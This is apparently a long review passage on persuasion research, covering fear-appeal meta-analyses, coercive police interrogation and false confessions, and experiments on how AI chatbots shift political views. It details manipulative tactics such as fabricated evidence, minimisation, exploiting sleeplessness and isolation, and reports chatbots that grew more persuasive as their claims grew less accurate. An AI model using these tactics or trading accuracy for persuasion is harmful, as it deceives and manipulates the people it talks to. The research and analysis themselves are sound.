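Fear appeals try to persuade people by stressing the harm they will suffer if they ignore some advice. Unlike hidden words, they work in the open, as when a cigarette packet carries a photograph of a diseased lung to frighten smokers. The evidence for their effects has also held up better when researchers combine studies. Fear appeals are harder to classify as manipulation, because the frightening part may be true.

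### What goes into a fear appeal

In a 1984 experiment on breast cancer, some women read that one woman in fourteen develops the disease. Others read the same figure followed by "You also run that risk!", which stressed how *susceptible* they were. The researchers also varied how *severe* the disease sounded. To make it sound more severe, they had some women read that many women die of breast cancer, whereas 90% to 95% recover from cancer of the uterus. To make it sound less severe, they had others read that doctors can cure a number of cases if they catch them early, whereas 90% of people with lung cancer die.

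The other half of a fear appeal is something the listener can do about the threat. Researchers call this efficacy, which covers both whether the advice would work and whether the listener could follow it. For the patient with high blood pressure, the threat is a stroke. Her doctor can use trial results to show that the drug would help, and can tell her that she could manage it because she needs only one tablet with breakfast.

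The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people respond to a warning by first judging the threat. If it seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they ask whether the advice would work and whether they could follow it. A patient warned about strokes who believes both will try to control the danger by taking the drug her doctor recommends. A patient who doubts either will try to control her fear instead, perhaps by deciding that strokes happen to other people or that the doctor is trying to manipulate her.

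### The average effect

*Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), a French edition of their 2000 paper, combined more than 100 articles and found that stronger fear appeals persuaded people somewhat more than weaker ones. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles, containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people, and found an average effect of d = 0.29 (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). Larger studies did not find smaller effects, so publication bias is probably less serious here than it was for priming, although only 9% of the articles were unpublished.

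Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people would book a vaccination without seeing any message. If people's inclination to book follows a bell curve and the message moves everyone up by 0.29 standard deviations, about 290 will book. That is 90 more people, and 710 still don't book.

The average combines what people thought, intended and did, which the table shows separately. The values of d in the first row are converted from correlations that Allen and Witte reported. The other rows include 95% confidence intervals.

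| Fear appeals | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger against weaker (Allen and Witte) | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Stressing severity only (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | 0.06 to 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.39 | -0.08 to 0.42 |
| Stressing susceptibility only (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | -0.51 to 1.47 | 0.15 to 0.59 | 0.01 to 0.88 |
| Stressing both (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.47 | 0.24 to 0.63 |

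Behaviour changed about as much as attitudes, which is surprising because people often fail to do what they say they will. One reason may be that different studies measured different outcomes. Another is that many studies relied on people's own reports. One study asked, "As a direct result of this message, did you seek help?", a question likely to lead people to credit the message.

The evidence that fear appeals change behaviour is weaker for vaccination. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference between a tetanus flipchart with a fear appeal and one without.

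### More fear doesn't seem to add much

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach suggested that a frightening message can backfire. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they described people who stopped paying attention, became hostile toward the person giving the message, or played down the threat. Later theorists predicted that persuasion would rise with fear up to a point and then fall.

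Testing this prediction requires at least three levels of fear in the same experiment, because what one researcher calls "moderate" another may call "low". Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples from such experiments. Highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, with a difference of -0.05, so on average the effect seems to level off rather than reverse.

This is only weak evidence of a ceiling. The confidence interval runs from -0.34 to 0.24, so extra fear could add nearly as much effect as the average fear appeal has. One result, from a group of 59 people who had already been vaccinated, is -2.58, and a simple average of the other 20 is slightly positive. Most studies also did not measure whether the messages meant to be more frightening actually frightened people more.

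Fear appeals frighten people much more than they persuade them. In 71 samples where researchers asked people about their fear, the appeals raised it by a d of 1.00, more than three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The gap is even larger for road safety. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* found a correlation of 0.64 between threatening messages and drivers' fear, but in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages about driving had an average effect of only 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

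One explanation, which the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues have proposed, is that emotions don't usually cause actions directly. On this view, fear mainly helps people learn which actions to avoid. A driver who frightens himself by overtaking on a bend may learn not to do it again, but a film about someone else's crash may teach him less.

### Whether people must feel able to act

Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that frightening people changes their behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances". In their view, threats work when people feel able to deal with them, which they call efficacy, and otherwise make people defensive. They accept as evidence only experiments that vary both threat and efficacy, assign people at random and measure behaviour. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found six studies that met similar standards. In those studies,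 threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31, and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high, with an effect of 0.71.

White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, reply that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. In the 2015 meta-analysis, which Dolores Albarracín co-wrote, messages had an average effect of 0.43 with an efficacy statement and still had an effect of 0.21 without one. Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, cite research from 2016 and 2017 which found that pictures on cigarette packets reduce smoking.

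The two sides are partly talking about different things. Kok and colleagues ask whether people *feel* able to act, while the figure of 0.21 comes from messages that did not *tell* them they could. Allen and Witte note that people who get no information about efficacy rely on past experience and existing beliefs. For example, a smoker who already thinks she could quit doesn't need to be told so. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, disagrees with Kok and colleagues about how confident smokers are that they can quit.

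Individual experiments support both sides. In a 1966 experiment with more than 700 people, fear helped change behaviour even with a low-efficacy message, with an effect of 0.36. The effect was 0.52 with a medium-efficacy message and 1.71 with a high-efficacy one. In a study of bulimia, fear reduced help-seeking when efficacy was low (-0.60) and increased it when efficacy was high (1.40), though each figure comes from only 22 people.

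Kok and colleagues seem right that it is risky to frighten people who see no way to avoid the threat. Allen and Witte found that stronger fear appeals increased defensive reactions by about 0.41, more than they changed attitudes or behaviour. But "rare" seems too strong, since many people can act on the advice, especially if they have to do so only once. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 on one-off actions, such as vaccination, and 0.21 on repeated actions, such as exercise. Albarracín herself told Medical Xpress (2015) that fear appeals are not a "panacea", and that teaching people the skills they need will usually work better.

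### Guilt, anger and humour

Messages meant to frighten people in an experiment may also stir other emotions. A smoker who sees a picture of a sick child might feel guilty, and one who reads how tobacco companies hid the risks might feel angry. Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that anger, disgust, guilt and other emotions could account for some of the effect that researchers attribute to fear.

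Two experiments in their collection hint that messages persuade people more when they are about someone else. In one from 1965, a message about a threat to the listener's family had an effect on attitudes of 0.84, compared with -0.52 for a threat to the listener. A 1996 experiment found an effect on intentions of 0.84 when the message referred to someone else and about zero when it referred to the reader. The reason might be guilt or love, or people may be less defensive about dangers to others. Each figure comes from about 50 people or fewer, so the results are only suggestive.

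*Effects of Fear and Humor Appeals in Public Service Announcements* describes research suggesting that humour might help by attracting attention and improving people's mood. Its effect may depend heavily on the audience. Hye Jin Yoon and Spencer Tinkham tested funny and serious advertisements, with stronger or weaker threats, on two kinds of audience. In one audience, the stronger threat had an effect of 0.60 in funny advertisements and -0.28 in serious ones. In the other, the figures were -0.58 and 0.62. Each figure comes from 48 people, so the exact sizes mean little, but a persuader who used the same joke on everyone might see no average effect.

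### Strong and weak arguments

A persuader can also try to improve the argument. The best-known theory of when this works is the elaboration likelihood model, by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about a message. People who are motivated and able to do this follow what the model calls the central route, and the quality of the arguments affects them most. Others follow the peripheral route and rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker is an expert.

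In one experiment, students heard a proposal to require an extra exam for graduation. If the exam would start the following year, strong arguments persuaded them much more than weak ones. If it would start in ten years, after they had left, the speaker's expertise mattered more. Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of such experiments supported the elaboration likelihood model's main prediction, that argument quality matters more when people are likely to think carefully.

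The model helps explain why a manipulator might want a tired listener. The patient who hadn't slept for two nights was less able to think about her doctor's claims, so their flaws mattered less. But the central route is not the same as rational persuasion, because researchers usually choose "strong" arguments by testing which ones make people think favourable thoughts. A convincing false argument therefore counts as strong.

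Fear appeals may also work better with strong arguments. Eight pairs of groups in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection received fear appeals with either strong or weak arguments for the recommended action. A simple average of the published effects is about 0.5 with strong arguments and about zero with weak ones. But the individual effects range from -1.09 to 2.12, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that frightened people still check whether the advice makes sense.

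| Change to the message | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Making the threat sound more severe or more likely (Allen and Witte) | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Making the advice sound more effective or easier to follow (Allen and Witte) | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| Using a fear appeal without an efficacy statement (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | 0.21 |
| Using a fear appeal with an efficacy statement (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | 0.43 |
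| Using high rather than moderate fear (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | -0.05 |

Telling people about the solution seems to persuade them at least as well as telling them about the threat. Neither has a large effect on average.

### What an average of 0.29 can hide

Chance explains about 15% of the variation between the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined, and the rest reflects real differences between messages, audiences and methods. They found no category of message or audience in which fear appeals backfired on average, but the appeals did backfire in some individual groups. In one small study, a fear appeal about condoms strengthened the intentions of women who regularly used them (an effect of 0.66) and weakened those of women who did not (-0.68).

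A poster has to use the same message for all of these people, but a doctor, a con artist or an AI system that can talk to someone first could find out whether fear is likely to work on that person and what they feel able to do.

Most of these experiments also tested a short message once. Of the 244 samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded the timing, 194 had their outcomes measured on the same day. Effects were not smaller in the 27 samples measured more than two weeks later, but that is a small number from which to judge whether the effects of fear last. These samples are even weaker evidence about what happens when someone frightens a person every day for a year.

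Finally, the effect of 0.29 does not measure manipulation. When a study had several comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues chose the one that received no message, if there was one. In such a study, the fear appeal had often informed people as well as frightened them. A woman who starts checking for lumps after learning how common breast cancer is may be responding sensibly to evidence. To isolate the effect of fear, experimenters would have to give both groups the same facts and frighten only one of them.

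What listeners already know can strongly affect how they respond to frightening messages. In a 1974 experiment, such messages about marijuana barely changed people's intentions, with effects of -0.05 among non-users and -0.17 among users. Frightening messages about a drug the researchers had made up had an effect of 1.66. People could compare the claims about marijuana with what they had seen or heard, but they knew nothing about the invented drug, so they had no obvious reason to doubt the warning.

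## False confessions in police interrogation

The volunteers in fear-appeal experiments usually see one short message and can leave when they like. A detective can keep a suspect in a room for most of a day, lie about the evidence, and hint that the questions will stop once the suspect confesses. Under these conditions some innocent people have confessed to murder, risking life in prison or execution. These confessions are among the best-documented cases of people acting against their own interests under someone else's influence, but what the detectives said only partly explains them.

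### How an interrogation works

American police once beat confessions out of suspects. After the Supreme Court overturned three convictions based on such confessions in 1936, police departments moved towards psychological methods. The most influential is the Reid technique, which John Reid developed in the 1940s. An investigator first interviews the suspect and looks for supposed signs of lying, such as slouching or avoiding eye contact. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), the latest scientific review of the subject, reports that ordinary people who try to spot lies are right about 54% of the time, and that training and experience make little difference. An investigator can therefore easily conclude that an innocent person is lying, and then assume the suspect is guilty.

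Innocent suspects often expose themselves to interrogation by agreeing to talk. In a mock-crime experiment, 81% of innocent participants gave up their rights to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Most of the innocent participants explained that they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide.

Interrogation manuals recommend a small, bare, soundproof room without windows, where the suspect is alone with the police. He has no friend to reassure him and no way to check what they tell him. Most interrogations last between half an hour and two hours, but a suspect who keeps denying the crime can face many more hours of questions. People tend to give too much weight to immediate consequences, and a confession ends the questioning at once, while the punishment is months away.

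If questioning continues through the night, the suspect also loses sleep, which makes it harder to think about consequences and easier to accept what a leading question implies. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* gives the example of Danial Williams, an American sailor who falsely confessed to a murder between five and six in the morning, after 11 hours of interrogation.

The police then try to make denial seem hopeless. In the United States, they may legally lie about the evidence. Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his parents in pools of blood. After several hours of accusations, a detective told him that his father had woken up in hospital and named him as the attacker. His father was still in a coma and died soon afterwards. Tankleff broke down and confessed, then spent 18 years trying to clear his name.

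At the same time, the interrogator makes confession seem less serious. He might tell a suspected thief that the company pays its staff too little, or ask a murder suspect whether he killed in cold blood or by accident, so that either answer is a confession. Psychologists call this minimisation. Kassin and a colleague had people read versions of a real interrogation. People expected a lighter sentence when the detective blamed the victim than when he didn't, much as if he had promised leniency. American courts have excluded confessions that police obtained with explicit promises, but suspects can infer a promise from remarks like these.

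Finally, suspects come to see confessing as the way to leave the interrogation. George Calicut, whom a Michigan court freed in 2026 after more than 25 years in prison, had never dealt with the police before a Detroit investigator questioned him about a murder. According to the Associated Press' *Detroit man whose confession to 1999 murder was coerced by rogue cop* (2026), prosecutors and Calicut's lawyers agreed that the investigator had offered to write a statement that would reduce the charge to manslaughter, so that he could get bail and go home. Calicut says he first saw the confession at his trial, so his case may involve fabrication as well as pressure.

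### Voluntary, compliant and internalised confessions

In 1985 Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman divided false confessions into three types. One type is the voluntary confession. People make these without pressure from the police, so they reveal little about the power of an interrogator. After the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son was kidnapped in 1932, about 200 people claimed to have done it. In one study, 17% of young detainees said they had falsely confessed to police, and about half of those said they did it to protect someone else.

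In a compliant confession, the suspect knows he is innocent but confesses to escape the interrogation or to get something he wants, such as sleep, a phone call or a drug. *The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World* (Drizin and Leo, 2004) describes the best-known example. In 1989, New York police questioned a group of teenagers about the rape of a woman who had been jogging in Central Park. Five of them, aged 14 to 16, confessed. Several said the police had promised to release them if they confessed, and one detective admitted lying to a boy about fingerprints. A sixth boy, whom all the others had named as a ringleader, never admitted to the rape. The five soon took back their confessions, but juries convicted them all. In 2002 a serial rapist said he had attacked the woman alone, and his DNA matched.

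In an internalised confession, the suspect comes to believe that he may have committed the crime. In 1973, 18-year-old Peter Reilly found his mother's body. The police questioned him for hours, gave him a lie-detector test they described as infallible, and told him he had failed. "This test is giving me doubts right now," he said. Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." Later he described a vivid memory of cutting his mother's throat with a razor. A jury convicted him, but the courts soon cleared him.

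Reilly may have reasoned correctly in his first step. Suppose a man is 99.9% sure that he did not kill his mother, so the odds that he did are 1 to 999. The police then tell him he failed a test that every guilty person fails but only one innocent person in 100,000 fails. By Bayes' rule, the odds that he did it rise to about 100 to 1. His mistake is believing the police about the test. A suspect who trusted his memory more than a machine would conclude that the test was wrong, and most suspects probably do.

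The second step is harder to explain as reasoning, because Reilly seems to have gone from inferring that he had killed her to remembering it. The psychologists Gísli Guðjónsson and James MacKeith argued that this happens when people distrust their own memories so much that they rely on what others tell them. It happens more easily when the suspect has a gap in memory. Gary Gauger's parents died of stab wounds on the family farm in Illinois. Detectives falsely told him that they had found blood-soaked clothes in his bedroom, and he concluded that he must have killed his parents during an alcoholic blackout.

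### What 125 proven cases have in common

Drizin and Leo collected 125 cases of proven false confession from 1971 to 2002. They included a case only if it was proven that the crime never happened, that the confessor could not physically have committed it, or that someone else did, or if scientific evidence such as DNA cleared the confessor. Three people in Alabama, for example, went to prison for killing a newborn baby whose supposed mother had been sterilised. Three men in Chicago confessed to crimes that took place while they were in jail.

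They could find the length of the interrogation in 44 cases.

| Interrogations that went on for more than | Number of the 44 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 37 | 84% |
| 12 hours | 22 | 50% |
| 24 hours | 5 | 11% |

The interrogations that produced false confessions lasted 16.3 hours on average, with a median of 12, while more than 90% of ordinary American interrogations last less than two hours. The figures for false confessions may be too high, because some came from newspapers, and lawyers sometimes count all the time a suspect spent in custody. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of longer questioning. Murder accounted for 81% of the false confessions, and police generally question murder suspects harder than suspects in minor crimes. An interrogation also tends to end when the suspect confesses, so the long ones partly reflect how long people held out.

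Some people were much easier to pressure than others. Among the confessors whose age Drizin and Leo knew, about a third were under 18 and 8% were over 40. Kassin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of personality tests in which people who had probably confessed falsely to police scored much higher on suggestibility (d = 1.09) and compliance (d = 1.28). In laboratory experiments, the difference in suggestibility was smaller (d = 0.33). The larger figures may be overstated, because researchers often cannot be certain which confessions in real cases were false.

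The extreme cases involve people who could barely defend themselves. The Innocence Project's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes Sandra Hemme, who served 43 years after falsely confessing to a murder while heavily medicated and in severe pain in a psychiatric hospital.

### Why these records cannot give a rate

The National Registry of Exonerations recorded more than 3,600 exonerations in the United States from 1989 to 2024. Of the people exonerated, 13% had themselves confessed, rising to 23% in murder cases. The Innocence Project, which also counts confessions by co-defendants, reports false confessions in nearly 30% of American DNA exonerations. A newer European register lists 136 cases from 20 countries, 37% of which involved false confessions.

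Recent years look similar. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* lists 147 exonerations that year. Michigan State University (2025) reports that 15% involved false confessions, which is about 22 people. HL (2026), a forensic science blog, quotes the Registry's next report, which counted 97 exonerations for 2025 by 6 April 2026. That number will rise as the Registry learns of more cases.

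These percentages don't measure how likely an innocent suspect is to confess. Suppose police interrogate 1,000 innocent people and 10 confess. Suppose also that courts convict 5 of those 10, and 20 of the other 990 because of mistaken witnesses or bad forensic evidence. If all 25 are later exonerated, false confessions will account for 20% of the exonerations, although only 1% of the innocent suspects confessed.

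Nobody knows the true rate of false confessions, because nobody knows how many innocent people police interrogate or how many of them confess. Many false confessors never appear in the registers because prosecutors drop the case, as they did for 64 of Drizin and Leo's 125, or because the suspect pleads guilty to a lesser crime and nobody looks again. *European exonerations* points out that people who confess voluntarily to protect someone else often do not want to clear their names. Proof also depends on luck, such as whether the police kept a testable sample.

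Researchers can also mistake guilty people for innocent ones. Cassell (1999) questioned whether everyone in Leo and Richard Ofshe's earlier collection of 60 cases was innocent. Drizin and Leo answered this kind of criticism by including only proven false confessions, and left out dozens of others that they thought most neutral observers would accept as false. Their cases show that interrogation can make innocent people confess to murder, but not how often it does.

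### False accusations in the laboratory

Experiments can measure how often innocent people confess, because researchers know who is innocent. Kassin and Katherine Kiechel ran the first well-known one in 1996. They asked students to type letters on a computer and warned them not to touch a certain key. The computer crashed, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key and asked for a signed confession. None of the students had touched it, but 48% signed. When another student, secretly working with the experimenters, said she had seen the accused student press the key, 94% signed.

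Kassin and Kiechel also tested whether the students believed the accusation. Someone waiting outside, who seemed to be the next participant, asked them what had happened. About 28% of all the students said things like "I hit the wrong button", without any hint that they were only repeating the accusation. This was more common among those who had typed fast and heard from the witness. Their belief was perhaps reasonable, since they could easily have touched a key without noticing and someone claimed to have seen it.

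Later experimenters added a financial penalty to the same method and still found that false evidence raised the number of confessions. In another experiment, Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade edited video of a gambling game to show participants taking money they had not taken. All of them confessed, and most came to believe they had taken the money.

Melissa Russano and colleagues tested confessions to an act that people could not do by accident. They asked students to solve some problems alone and others with a partner, who was secretly working with the experimenters. The partner asked some of the students for help with a problem that each student was supposed to solve alone. An experimenter later accused every student of cheating and asked for a signed confession. Some students heard minimising remarks, some got an offer of leniency, some got both, and some got neither.

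| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Likelihood ratio of a confession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.7 |
| Offer of leniency | 72% | 14% | 5.1 |
| Minimising remarks | 81% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 |

The tactics raised the confession rate among guilty students, but they raised it by a larger factor among innocent ones, so each confession became weaker evidence of guilt. An investigator who thought a student equally likely to be guilty or innocent could be 88% sure of guilt after a confession obtained without the tactics, but only 67% sure after one obtained with both.

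Jennifer Perillo and Kassin found in 2011 that a bluff, which ought to frighten only the guilty, can also lead innocent people to confess. Police sometimes bluff by mentioning evidence that might identify the culprit, such as a sample they have sent to a laboratory, without saying that it points to the suspect. In the study, innocent students were more likely to confess to crashing a computer when the experimenter said it had recorded their keystrokes, apparently because they expected the record to clear them later. Jeffrey Deskovic, who spent 16 years in prison for a rape and murder he did not commit, gave a similar reason for his confession: "I thought it was all going to be O.K. in the end."

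In a 2016 study, Steven Frenda and colleagues kept some participants awake all night and let others sleep, then falsely accused them in the morning of having pressed a forbidden key. Half of the sleepless participants signed a confession at the first request, compared with 18% of those who had slept. *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* (Lo, Chong and colleagues, 2016) found that young adults and teenagers who were short of sleep were also more likely to mix misleading information into their memories of an event.

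These results suggest that losing a whole night's sleep affects people much more than the few minutes of self-control in the ego-depletion studies. In *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues (2025) tried to separate tiredness from the pressure of having to choose. They asked students about past misdeeds. In one group, each denial led to 32 tedious questions, while admissions seemed likely to lead to a meeting with a police officer. A second group answered the same number of tedious questions whatever they said. The researchers then measured how long the students persisted with unsolvable puzzles. The pressure of choosing seemed to reduce persistence, both alone and combined with tiredness. Tiring students with the puzzles before the interview made no detectable difference.

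In 2014 Christian Meissner and colleagues combined the experiments that compared accusatorial questioning with information gathering, in which the interviewer builds rapport and asks open questions. In the laboratory, accusatorial methods produced more true confessions and more false ones. Information gathering maintained or increased true confessions and reduced false ones. In a 2023 update that Kassin and colleagues cite, the odds of a false confession were 4.34 times higher with false evidence than with information gathering, and 4.00 times higher with minimisation. If 20% of innocent people confessed to an interviewer who gathered information, an odds ratio of 4.34 would mean that about 52% confessed to one who used false evidence.

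Defenders of accusatorial methods object that students in staged exercises have little to lose. Real suspects would surely resist harder, which is a good reason not to apply these percentages to murder suspects. But real suspects also face far more pressure than students do, so the experiments don't show whether the true rate of false confession is higher or lower. They do show that lies about evidence raise the rate when people are free to leave.

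### Memories of crimes that never happened

Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter went further in 2015 by trying to make students remember committing a crime they had not committed. They asked parents or other caregivers about the students' childhoods and chose students who had never committed a crime. They interviewed each student three times, about a week apart. The interviewer described a real event from the student's early teens and an invented one, such as an assault that had led to contact with the police, and said the student's family had reported both. When students couldn't remember the invented event, the interviewer encouraged them to imagine it and told them that most people could recover such memories if they tried.

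Shaw and Porter classified about 70% of the students they had accused of a crime as having a false memory of it. Wade and colleagues recoded the transcripts in 2018 with a stricter scheme, which required a person to remember the event and not just accept or speculate about it. They found false memories in 26% to 30% of the students. Many of the others believed the event had happened but did not remember it.

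The lower figure is still remarkable to someone studying persuasion, and a false belief can do harm without a false memory. The interviewers did not hold the students in custody or threaten them. They relied on the students' trust in their families, on true details that made the false ones credible, and on three conversations. This is a crude version of the "memory illusions" that Yudkowsky and Soares imagined, though it took weeks and, by the stricter count, failed with most people. The students also had little reason to doubt a researcher or to check with their parents.

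### What a persuader without a locked room could use

A persuader who can only send messages could reproduce most of what the detective says. He can claim to have evidence, excuse the act, pretend to sympathise and hint at a better outcome. He might have an advantage in faking evidence, because Nash and Wade's edited video worked on every participant, and software can now produce a convincing fake recording in minutes. He can also return week after week, as Shaw and Porter did.

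Someone seeking a confession by text message could not easily reproduce the conditions of an interrogation room. A suspect in the room cannot hang up, and every hour of denial adds to the strain on him. Without that strain, the detective's offer of a way out would have no appeal. The threat of a murder charge is also believable because the police can act on it. Control of the surroundings can also support a lie, as in the case Kassin and colleagues describe of Roman Zadorov, a suspect in Israel. Detectives told him that they had found the victim's blood on his belongings. He thought this was impossible and asked his cellmate, who was an undercover detective, whether police could make up evidence. The cellmate said they wouldn't, and Zadorov confessed. Someone who receives a similar lie by text message can ask a friend or a lawyer, or look up the law.

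Some of the missing conditions might arise without force. A persuader cannot keep people awake, but he can wait for a bad moment. Heemskerk and colleagues cite evidence that questioning people at a time of day that doesn't suit them, such as early morning for a night owl, can make them more likely to incriminate themselves. Some people already spend hours a day, often late at night, talking to a chatbot, and some have few other people to ask. A fraudster can also pose as a police officer over the phone and tell the victim not to talk to anyone, which isolates her for as long as she believes him.

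### Changed belief or mere compliance

Many of the most famous confessors never came to believe they were guilty. The Central Park boys expected to go home, and took back their confessions soon afterwards. Brendan Dassey, a Wisconsin teenager, asked soon after confessing to murder whether he would be back at school in time for a project. Threats and incentives changed what these suspects did, and most of that influence was coercion. False evidence mattered because it made denial look useless to them, whatever they believed about their guilt.

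In an internalised false confession, an innocent suspect comes to believe that he or she committed the crime. Nobody knows what share of false confessions are of this kind. Ofshe and Leo observed that the belief is often temporary, and called these confessions "persuaded" instead. Michael Crowe was 14 when police used false evidence to convince him that he had stabbed his sister. "All I know is I did it," he said. Prosecutors dropped the charges after tests found her blood on a drifter's clothes.

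Other suspects kept believing they were guilty. Five of the six people whom Icelandic courts convicted over two supposed murders in the 1970s came to distrust their memories, and believed in their own guilt for between a month and several years. Six people in Beatrice, Nebraska, went to prison for a murder, and DNA tests cleared them 20 years later. Four had confessed after police told them that evidence implicated them and a police psychologist suggested they had repressed their memories. Two still had vivid memories of the crime after the tests cleared them.

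## Experiments on why AI conversations persuade

A chatbot has almost none of a detective's advantages, yet the short conversations Simon described moved people's political views by about 10 points. Researchers have varied the AI model, its instructions and the length of its messages to find out what causes this shift.

### Larger models and single messages

Larger language models usually perform better, so researchers first checked whether they were also more persuasive. For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 messages on 10 American political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, a single message of about 200 words moved readers' views 5.77 points on average, about as far as a message written by a human.

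Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. On the best-fitting curve, a model about ten times larger than the largest in the experiment would gain less than one point. Larger models did better mainly because they more often wrote coherent, on-topic text, and once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer predicted persuasion. Any model that can write a readable argument seems to achieve most of the persuasion possible in 200 words.

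This levelling off suggests a ceiling for single messages, but the readers couldn't reply, and nobody had trained the models to persuade. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring a message to its reader nor letting people interact with the AI was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Later, larger experiments mostly found the same for tailoring but not for interaction.

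### What makes a conversation more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran these British experiments and reported them in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the final version of which appeared in *Science* in December 2025. They compared 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, chatted with an AI that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. They could have left after two exchanges for the same pay, but the average chat lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

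Besides finding that conversations beat single messages, the researchers measured how much various changes to the AI added.

| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 possible replies, for open-source models | 2.32 |
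| The same method, for commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training the model to imitate successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the AI information about the listener | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, which is the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change the listener's mind most, and used it to choose among possible replies. With its help, a small open-source model went from moving people about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o, so training for persuasion can make up for a large difference in size.

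The small effect of personal information is some evidence against the theory that an AI would persuade by finding each person's weak points. The AI could see up to nine facts about the listener, such as age and party, as well as the listener's own explanation of their view. No method of using this information added more than one point. However, a few facts about someone fall far short of an accurate model of how they think, and an AI could adapt to what the listener wrote even without those facts.

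The researchers also gave the AI one of eight instructions at random. The one that emphasised facts and evidence did best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political campaigning did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

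To explain the pattern, the researchers measured *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Among the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.99 is too wide to tell from these eight instructions alone how strong the relationship is. Across all the variations in the experiments, claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion.

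A fact-checking model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional human fact-checkers, judged 81% of the claims accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also selected the 500 conversations with the combination of features that should persuade best. These moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. They contained about 22 claims each, about 30% of them inaccurate, while an average conversation contained between five and six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

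The false claims may be a by-product of needing so many facts. David Rand, who worked on this study, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that an AI that needs enough facts will eventually "run out of good ones". The researchers told one model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims help persuade.

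### Voters in three countries

In a study published in *Nature* on the same day, Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested whether AI could change how people felt about candidates rather than policies. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and assigned each a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

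According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters just over 2 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report a double-digit effect for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

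The chatbots shifted opinions more where people were probably less settled. By 2024, most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump, but probably few people in Massachusetts had spent years thinking about psychedelics. We would expect this pattern if the chatbots worked partly by informing people. Chatbots also moved a candidate's opponents more than supporters, who had presumably already heard most of their own side's case.

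Facts seem to have caused much of the chatbots' persuasive effect. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions* that the effect fell by more than half when the researchers barred the chatbots from using facts and evidence. Discussing policy also persuaded people more than discussing a candidate's personality. Most of the claims were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false ones in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

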